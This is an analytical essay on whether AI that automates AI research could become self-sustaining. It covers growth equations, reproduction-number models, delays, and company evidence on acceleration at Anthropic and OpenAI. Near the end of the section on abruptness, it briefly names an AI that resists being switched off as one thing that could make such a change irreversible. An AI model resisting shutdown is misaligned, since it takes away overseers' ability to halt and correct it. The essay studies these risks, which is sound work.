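The index does contain one change of pace. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. METR's time horizons sped up by a similar factor. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, found that they had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In the terms set out earlier this is a lasting rise in the growth rate, and it roughly doubled the pace. The horizon then kept growing at about the new rate. It was 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for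 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which works out at one doubling every three to three and a half months. (The range allows for a correction in March 2026 that lowered METR's recent values by up to 20 per cent.)

DeepMind's early-2025 view therefore still fits the broad measures up to September 2026, at least when progress is measured against time. Nobody outside the companies can properly check it against inputs. Newer results on single tests fit it less well in one respect. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and on the same day the same model scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and manages its memory. The better harness used memory features that OpenAI had designed. Shah and colleagues had warned that studies of smooth progress usually keep such software fixed, and that a cheap improvement to it could give users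 of an existing model abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

A jump in the length of tasks that AI can complete would now be hard to detect. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours". A model that can complete week-long tasks could therefore get much the same result as one that can complete month-long tasks.

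## When AI research that uses AI becomes self-sustaining

Like a nuclear chain reaction, AI research that uses AI has a threshold above which it becomes self-sustaining. Each advance gives researchers a better tool for finding the next one, but it also leaves fewer easy discoveries to make. If the better tools speed up research more than the shortage of easy discoveries slows it down, progress keeps accelerating even when nobody adds people or chips. Otherwise, AI still helps AI research, but the speed-up fades.

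*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the loop into two parts. As AI systems get better and faster at research, they enlarge the effective research workforce. This workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from such a loop. Economists and computer scientists have since modelled the loop with equations, and many of the solutions don't produce an explosion.

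### Three kinds of growth

Let A be the level of AI on some scale. The simplest model of the loop is

rate of change of A = k × A^r

where k sets the overall pace and the exponent r determines how strongly the present level affects further progress. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(r − 1). If r is less than 1, this rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is greater than 1, the rate rises and growth is singular: each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

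Suppose A starts at 1 and at first grows at 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

| Years from the start | A if r = 0.8 | A if r = 1 | A if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

The highest and lowest values differ by 5 per cent after one year, but by a factor of about 4,000 after nine years.

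Ord (2026), an Oxford researcher, doubts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought in August, that anyone in the field expects the infinity predicted by the equation to happen. The equation must stop describing reality before the date when it reaches infinity. Even Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the singularity, thought a mathematical one unlikely because, as Ord quotes him, it is hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". An equation that holds only for a while can still be useful, because growth this fast may cover an enormous range of ability in a short time.

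### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models take r from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.74 times as fast. β (beta), which is greater than zero, measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, technology's percentage growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time technology doubles.

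With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is less than 1, so the growth rate falls as A rises. Jones attributed the steady growth of technology to a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers.

AI changes this because better technology can itself supply the researchers. Let A now be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work it does per unit of compute, and let C be the compute that runs it. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

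rate of change of A = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, the factor multiplying A is constant, and the equation reduces to the simple model with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β. With λ at 0.8 and β at 0.5, r is 1.3 and A reaches infinity in finite time. If more duplication lowers λ to 0.4, r is 0.9 and growth fades, even though AI does all the work in both cases.

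80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from an organisation that gives career advice, turns the condition into a question. If research effort on AI algorithms doubles while the number of chips stays the same, do the algorithms at least double in quality? In Jones's model, each doubling of effort brings λ/β doublings of efficiency. With 0.8 and 0.5 that is 1.6 doublings, or about a threefold gain. The same chips can then do about three times as much research, which more than pays for the next doubling of effort. With 0.4 and 0.5 the gain is 1.74 times, which doesn't quite pay for it. (Several papers use the letter r for the ratio λ/β instead of the exponent. The two numbers usually differ, but both exceed 1 under the same condition.)

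This models what Ord calls a labour explosion more than an intelligence explosion, since the AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, makes an objection that points the other way. Jones's equation lets quantity make up for any lack of quality, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Self-sustaining acceleration then has two conditions:

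λ × η > β, and λ × μ > (1 − s) × β

A one per cent advance in technology raises efficiency by η (eta) per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) per cent. The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. When s is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for any shortfall on another.

Both conditions must be met, however far one of them is exceeded. If efficiency rises quickly but AI is slow to take over new tasks, the tasks left to people limit the overall pace of research, as in Amdahl's law. If AI takes over tasks quickly but gets no more efficient, its operators have to spread the same chips over more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

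Tadepalli's model also drops the requirement in earlier models that AI take over every task. The human share of tasks never reaches zero, but progress can still accelerate if that share shrinks fast enough. The objection is therefore less damaging to the idea of an explosion than it first appears. It rules out an explosion driven by large numbers of mediocre AI researchers, but an explosion wouldn't require a machine that can do everything.

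### Adding up the loops

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a more general rule that doesn't depend on Jones's formula. They multiply the elasticities along each path by which better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements, then add up the products. With people and compute held fixed, acceleration is self-sustaining if the total exceeds 1, growth is exponential if it equals 1, and growth fades if it is lower.

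Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms directly speeds up the discovery of new ones by 0.2 per cent. It also makes AI models 0.5 per cent more capable, and each extra 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 1.2 per cent. The total speed-up is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.8 per cent. When algorithms become twice as good, researchers therefore make improvements about 1.74 times as fast (2^0.8). They would have to make them twice as fast to maintain the percentage growth rate, so that rate falls.

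Now suppose AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that each extra 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 2 per cent. The total is 0.2 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.2. Doubling the quality of algorithms now speeds up discovery 2.3 times, and growth accelerates. Nothing else about the laboratory has to change, and people may still be doing much of the work. Equally, a laboratory could automate all its research and still have a total below 1 if ideas were getting harder to find quickly enough. (Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate puts the real total below 1 at present, as the next section discusses.)

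The total can also change over time, so acceleration that is self-sustaining today may stop tomorrow. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and give two reasons to expect one. First, AI may improve some algorithms but not others. If a training run uses half its compute on a process that AI can't improve, then even eliminating the other half would only halve the compute needed. Second, the algorithms that AI improves may be near their ceiling. If a piece of code uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient.

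Acceleration may also be largely confined to AI research. Better algorithms are comparatively easy to recognise, because a computer can measure whether a program runs faster, but many other kinds of work have no such test. AI could therefore get better at improving algorithms much faster than it gets better at other valuable work, and AI research would then change abruptly without an equally abrupt change in the economy.

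### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses the condition as a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects:

R = χ × a / σ

Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, measures research capability, x, on a logarithmic scale, so equal steps represent equal percentage increases. The gain a is how much a small step in capability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. The fraction χ (chi) is the part of this gain that remains after testing, training and everything else between an idea and a working new model. The hardness σ (sigma) is how much harder the same step makes further progress.

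For example, an improvement could make later research 6 per cent more productive, but half of that gain might be lost because people can't review AI's work fast enough, leaving 3 per cent. If the improvement also makes further progress 4 per cent harder, R is 0.75 and the loop is subcritical, so the improvement's effects die away over successive rounds. If it makes further progress only 2 per cent harder, R is 1.5 and the loop is supercritical, so the effects grow. In Jones's equation with AI labour, χ × a corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R is again the ratio λ/β.

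The budget does not appear in R. In Burtsev's basic model, a laboratory that doubles its baseline research effort makes discoveries twice as fast but also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, and the balance between them stays the same. A rich laboratory can therefore advance very quickly with R at 0.5, while a poor one advances slowly with R at 1.5. Fast progress and self-amplifying progress are different things, and a steep curve is evidence only of the first. (Extra compute can still affect R indirectly, for instance by letting a laboratory test more of the ideas that AI produces.)

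A feedback loop can also speed up progress considerably without becoming supercritical. Burtsev simulated how long AI would take to reach two levels of capability, one standing for human-level AI and the other for superintelligence. Without feedback, AI reached them after 24 and 96 years. With weak feedback that kept R below 1 throughout, it reached the higher level 22 years earlier. With the strongest feedback, it reached the two levels after 4.5 and 4.95 years, so the takeoff between them shrank from 72 years to less than six months. These results are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to produce different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured the actual strength directly.

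R also changes as AI improves. Burtsev assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit, at x = 1. In the main example, progress gets harder as x approaches this limit, with σ = 2/(1 − x). The table assumes that the realised gain, χ × a, stays at 5. Its last column shows how fast x rises compared with the start, ignoring delays.

| Capability x | Hardness σ | R | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
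| 0 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Progress speeds up until x reaches 0.6, where R falls to 1 and amplification ends without anyone intervening. Progress then slows down, but at x = 0.8 it is still more than twice as fast as it was at the start.

A new approach could start the process again. If a breakthrough raised the limit from 1 to 2 when x was 0.8, σ would fall from 10 to 1.67 and R would jump from 0.5 to 3. Self-amplification might therefore come in several episodes with quieter periods between them. Each episode would end when researchers had used up most of what one approach could offer.

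### Laboratories that amplify each other

Several laboratories may be supercritical together even if none of them is on its own. Suppose an improvement at one laboratory leads to 0.6 of an equal improvement there in the next round. On its own, the laboratory's gains shrink from 1 to 0.6, then 0.36, and eventually die away. Now add a second, identical laboratory, and suppose each also gains 0.5 of the other's improvement by learning from its publications, software and former staff. If both start with an improvement of 1, each gains 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 in the next round, then 1.21, then 1.33, and the gains keep growing.

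When laboratories differ, Burtsev arranges the numbers in a table, with a row for each laboratory that receives a gain and a column for each that produces it. The joint reproduction number is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor that eventually multiplies all the gains each round. For two laboratories that each retain 0.6, it equals 0.6 plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. If one laboratory learns 0.5 from the other but gives nothing back, that product is zero and the joint value is only 0.6, because copying in one direction helps the copier but doesn't create a feedback loop.

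In one of Burtsev's simulated comparisons, an open group of laboratories had the shortest takeoff, about 2.8 years, although no laboratory was supercritical at the start and each put in 20 per cent less effort than in the reference case. Closed laboratories took 6.1 years, even though one of them began exactly at the threshold. The comparison shows that a company could correctly find its own loop to be subcritical when the loop across its whole industry is not. It doesn't show that openness is faster in reality, because the settings are again invented and the cases differ in several respects.

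AI companies earn more as their models improve, and they spend much of the revenue on chips, which improve the models further. Cunningham and colleagues include these loops in the same method by giving algorithms, data and each use of compute its own row and column in a matrix. Progress is then self-sustaining only if the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1, a test that replaces the sum of elasticities. Investment might sustain an acceleration that research alone could not, though only as fast as companies can build data centres.

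### How long one round takes

The simple equations assume that every tiny improvement immediately helps with the next, but researchers first have to train a new model, check it and start using it. Burtsev includes such a delay, and as a result a small extra gain can't grow by more than a factor of R per development cycle, however much effort a laboratory puts in. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the limit is a factor of 2.25 a year.

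Ord shows that the delay also determines whether singular growth is possible. He calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time, a term from population biology and nuclear physics. For example, if A starts at 1, its rate of change equals A × A and feedback is continuous, A reaches infinity in one year. If researchers complete one round a year and add A × A each time, A has only reached 2 by then. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. This growth is very fast, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

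Singular growth therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must shorten towards zero quickly enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. Rounds that halve in length each time meet this condition. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, small improvements are enough, such as adding 1 to A in every round.

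The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an example in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose people take two years to double the speed of computers, and AI researchers running on those computers then take over the job. The AI researchers now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years in total, after which computers would be infinitely fast.

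Now suppose that, however fast the researchers think, nobody can design, make and install a new generation of computers in less than three months. The first four doublings still take three years and nine months. After that, every doubling takes three months, so growth is exponential again, at eight times the original pace. After four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast, and after five years they are 512 times as fast.

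Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. An AI can rewrite the software that surrounds it in seconds, but it soon runs out of useful changes if the model itself stays the same. Replacing the machines that print the finest patterns on chips may take decades. He considers it plausible that progress would be exponential at the speed of human research, then accelerate for a period as the growth rate rose, then become exponential again at the speed of machines, and finally level off.

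The absence of a singularity is not much comfort because, as Ord points out, even a constant tenfold speed-up would pack a decade of human research into each year. Whether growth leads to a singularity still matters for interpreting evidence. If some measure of AI grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, extrapolating with the simple equation would give an infinite value at a finite date. But if the monthly growth rate just kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure would remain finite at every date.

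A measure can also reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose engineers track how long an AI system works on average between mistakes on a certain kind of task. If it stops making mistakes, the average becomes infinite, but the share of correct answers only rises to 100 per cent. Ord gives METR's time horizon as a similar case. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of tasks in METR's collection, but the system might still be worse than people at learning new things.

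### Software, chip design and chip factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the idea of delays to three loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research that chip designers and manufacturers now do. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials. The chances below, which Forethought calls very rough, assume that AI has taken over all the work in the loop and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere.

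| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone makes progress accelerate | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new leading model | 50% | a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | a millionfold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

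(Effective compute is the amount of compute adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it.)

Forethought thinks faster feedback loops are less likely to sustain themselves. Chip production is the strongest case because factories have nearly constant returns. As 80,000 Hours explains, doubling the number of workers, tools and factories can about double output. Nobody can build more workers today, but robots would remove that obstacle. Output would then grow exponentially even without new ideas, and any improvement in the robots would increase the growth rate. Progress in algorithms may not sustain itself in this way, because researchers can't discover the same idea twice.

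Suppose that one cycle of each loop doubled AI's effective compute, and that a cycle took three months for software, one year for chip technology and three years for chip production. After a year, the software loop would have multiplied effective compute by 16 and the chip technology loop by two, while the first new factory would still be under construction. The chip production loop is the most likely to accelerate, but its long cycle makes it the least able to do so abruptly. Forethought expects the loops to start in this order, with software first, and to add to one another. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for the first two together and about 90 per cent for all three.

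In one of its scenarios, a software explosion slows after a roughly thousandfold gain, and a slower but larger expansion through chips follows years later. In another, progress in software and chip design never becomes self-sustaining, and overall progress picks up gradually once robots build the factories. 80,000 Hours describes a roughly similar split among people who study the question. Those who consider the software loop most important tend to expect an intelligence explosion lasting three to twelve months, while those who emphasise chips and robots tend to expect one that builds up over five to twenty years.

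Delays also make some very high speeds doubtful. Forethought gives a theoretical maximum at which effective compute would double about once a day. At that rate, software would reach the limit of its roughly trillionfold room for improvement in about forty days, less than half the time that one training run now takes. Progress could be that fast only if the loop became far shorter, or if AI found large improvements that needed no new training run. Forethought notes that the delays may shrink, and that fine-tuning an existing model already takes much less time than training a new one, but it doesn't show that either would be enough.

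### Abruptness without irreversibility

In all these models, the threshold separates very different futures, but growth changes only gradually as AI research crosses it. The percentage growth rate is falling slightly just before R reaches 1 and rising slightly just afterwards. The change becomes abrupt only if R then stays well above 1 for many rounds of the loop and the rounds are short. The delays make an overnight transition implausible, but one that takes months is possible if the software loop is strong enough.

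Whether anyone could undo such a change is a separate question that the equations don't settle. In Jones's equation with AI labour, the pace of progress is proportional to C^λ, so progress would stop at once if operators took away all the compute. This is true whether the loop is supercritical (r = 1.3, for example) or subcritical (r = 0.9).

If amplification ended, AI would keep the capability it had already reached. This is an assumption of the models, which treat each discovery as permanent, and not a result derived from them. Burtsev's simulations inherit the assumption, which is why a short supercritical episode in them leaves AI permanently ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

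Going back to human researchers would not restore the old pace of progress. If β is 0.5 and AI has raised efficiency a hundredfold, the same researchers would improve it at a tenth of their former percentage rate, because AI would already have made the easier discoveries. They would still keep the benefit of those discoveries.

The change is irreversible only if something else prevents people from stopping the loop or makes stopping too harmful. The equations leave out these obstacles, which might include an AI that resists being switched off, a rival that continues anyway, or an economy that can no longer function without the chips.

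## How strong the research feedback is today

AI already does much of the work of building AI, and since late 2025 Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast as before. Neither fact shows that the feedback loop could keep accelerating progress if a company stopped adding staff and chips. No leading company has tried this, so researchers have to estimate the strength of the loop from its parts.

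### Fifteen per cent needed, nine per cent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1.

One measure of this feedback is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year. Staff numbers and the compute used for experiments have also grown about threefold a year, so the return is about 1.

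The formula also includes the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute, which raises its ECI score by about 4.5 points. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, this becomes 6.5 points for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of efficiency.

The remaining number is how much research effort rises when AI gains one ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculated that it would have to be 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

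To see why, suppose researchers gain one ECI point through algorithms alone. This requires making the algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which uses up some of the easier discoveries. With a return of 1, researchers then need about 15 per cent more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Progress accelerates if the better model supplies more than that; if it supplies less, progress slows unless the company hires people or buys chips. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive to sustain the pace by itself.

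The estimate of how much each point adds to productivity is much cruder. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey for the April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded.

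Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the true value below 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and they expect the value of a point to be rising. Modest changes to the inputs can reverse the result:

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
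| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 9% |
| Staff are twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Staff time makes up only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| Staff are 12 times as productive | 15% | 16% |

The tenfold figure is one of the published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and it covers every stage of model development. Fivefold growth in research effort is only an illustration, but there is a reason to suspect that effort has been growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. (The share must have started at 1 per cent or less.)

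The last row comes from informal polls at Anthropic. Staff using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is close to the break-even figure of 11.7 over 16 points. But the internal model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain should be spread over more points, which weakens the evidence. If staff time is only a third of research effort, even a twelvefold gain amounts to about 5 per cent a point.

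A more recent comparison is harder to dismiss. The same staff reported gains twice as large as those they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken at face value, this doubling passes the threshold if the two models are less than 4.5 points apart, or less than 1.5 points apart if staff time counts for a third.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a method that needs no surveys. It treats one extra ECI point as equivalent to running more copies of the same AI researcher, and older studies imply 15 to 30 per cent more copies. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the gain in research effort. At 30 per cent, the loop would pass the threshold only if running AI took more than half the research budget, and at 15 per cent even the whole budget would not quite be enough. The companies don't publish the share, and the studies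 date from 2023, but on this calculation the loop is unlikely to have passed the threshold while running AI was still a small expense.

### What the companies count

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared software, that Claude writes. The company's *When AI builds itself* puts this share at more than 80 per cent in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

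Counting lines of code measures volume, so a long-winded program counts for more than a short one, and a routine test counts as much as a new training method of the same length. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a far larger increase than any estimate of how much its research has sped up. One reason for the gap is that people still have to review the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this review has become the constraint, and that Anthropic calls this an example of Amdahl's law.

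Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers more than programming. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates with people and does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

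The index has risen steeply, but it doesn't measure how fast research is going. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude now leads had once taken 26 per cent of researchers' time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with the other work, or smaller, since people still supervise what Claude leads. The mix of work may have changed too, because researchers with AI labour start projects they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

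In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include choosing the problem or specify how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI says its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably won't keep pace with those measures. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Ramez Naam reads the company's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, wider use of agents is weak evidence that each new model is a much better researcher than the last.

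Anthropic has tested judgement more directly, by comparing the decisions Claude and human researchers make during AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. This is an improvement in one of the skills in which people were expected to stay ahead longest, though it is much smaller than the growth in merged code.

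None of these figures is linked to the pace of AI progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes several additional measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff. Companies could publish that share without revealing research secrets, and it would help fill the gap in the 15 per cent calculation. For now, the public depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out.

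### Anthropic's twofold threshold

One company, Anthropic, has a threshold for the pace of progress itself. Under its safety policy, the threshold is met if AI has doubled the rate at which capabilities improve, so that one year brings what used to take two. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the overall figure was above two.

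METR was allowed to read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR's larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best outside evidence so far. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

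That interval understates the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analysis methods, and a figure of 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models make this reading much harder to defend.

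The acceleration is more certain than its cause. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR doubts they explain why it lasted.

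Another possible explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to these models. But the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so METR's baseline already includes their arrival. They could explain the later rise only if the same kind of training had begun to improve capabilities faster.

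Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the research and said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

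Even so, the study lets us compare the productivity gains staff report with the progress of the models. Staff report a twelvefold gain, while the models are improving about twice as fast. Exaggeration could explain the gap, but both figures could also be accurate. If staff time makes up a third of research effort and compute the rest, a twelvefold gain in staff productivity raises total effort by a factor of only 2.3.

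Anthropic has since changed its position, telling American regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in a report dated one day earlier, the company judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the report is about a single model, while the statement to regulators is about where the research is going.

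A company could meet this threshold without meeting the 15 per cent condition. It could double its pace with AI's help and then stay at the new pace, or need ever more chips to stay there. Anthropic kept adding compute throughout the period METR studied. METR did not find convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year, which is a reason to expect further acceleration. But it also judged that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. In the terms used earlier, there is fairly good evidence at one company for a lasting rise in the growth rate, but none yet for a change of regime.

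### What happens to people's productivity

A trial that METR ran in early 2025 shows why self-reports need this much caution. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who knew their projects well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. It increased their time by 19 per cent, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

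The models in that trial are long out of date, so its results are not a reliable estimate of how AI affects programmers now. But it still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. A second METR trial, which began later in 2025, pointed towards a speed-up among returning programmers, but its range of uncertainty included no effect. Some programmers also would no longer do certain tasks without AI and held them back from the trial, so it probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most, and this problem will only get worse.

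METR (2026) therefore turned to a larger survey of technical workers, which asked separately about speed and value. Speed is how much less time a task takes with AI, and value is how much more useful the work is to the worker or the team. If someone uses AI to make ten charts in an hour instead of a day, but only one was worth making, the speed-up is much larger than the gain in value. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the survey's estimates as gains of 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold figure from Anthropic's staff.

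A similar gap appears in what programmers publish. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is an early step in making software, and people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users. The study covers software in general, and an AI company might keep more of the gain because it can readily use every improvement to its own training code. But if activity and output differ this much in ordinary software, the amount of merged code is a poor measure of research progress.

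### Are good ideas running out?

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case from diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). His main example of ideas getting harder to find is chip-making, where doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains on tasks such as chess. An intelligence explosion would need growth to accelerate over a long period despite both trends, and Thorstad thinks supporters of the idea have not produced strong enough evidence for such an extraordinary claim.

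The history is right, but it doesn't settle whether a loop is possible. Chips in the 1970s did not do the research that improved them, and the argument for a loop is that AI could supply the extra 18-fold effort. The linear gains are also less damaging to that argument than they seem. ECI scores rise linearly too, by about 4.5 points for each doubling of compute, and the 15 per cent threshold already accounts for that. The strength of the loop depends on how much more research each extra point makes possible.

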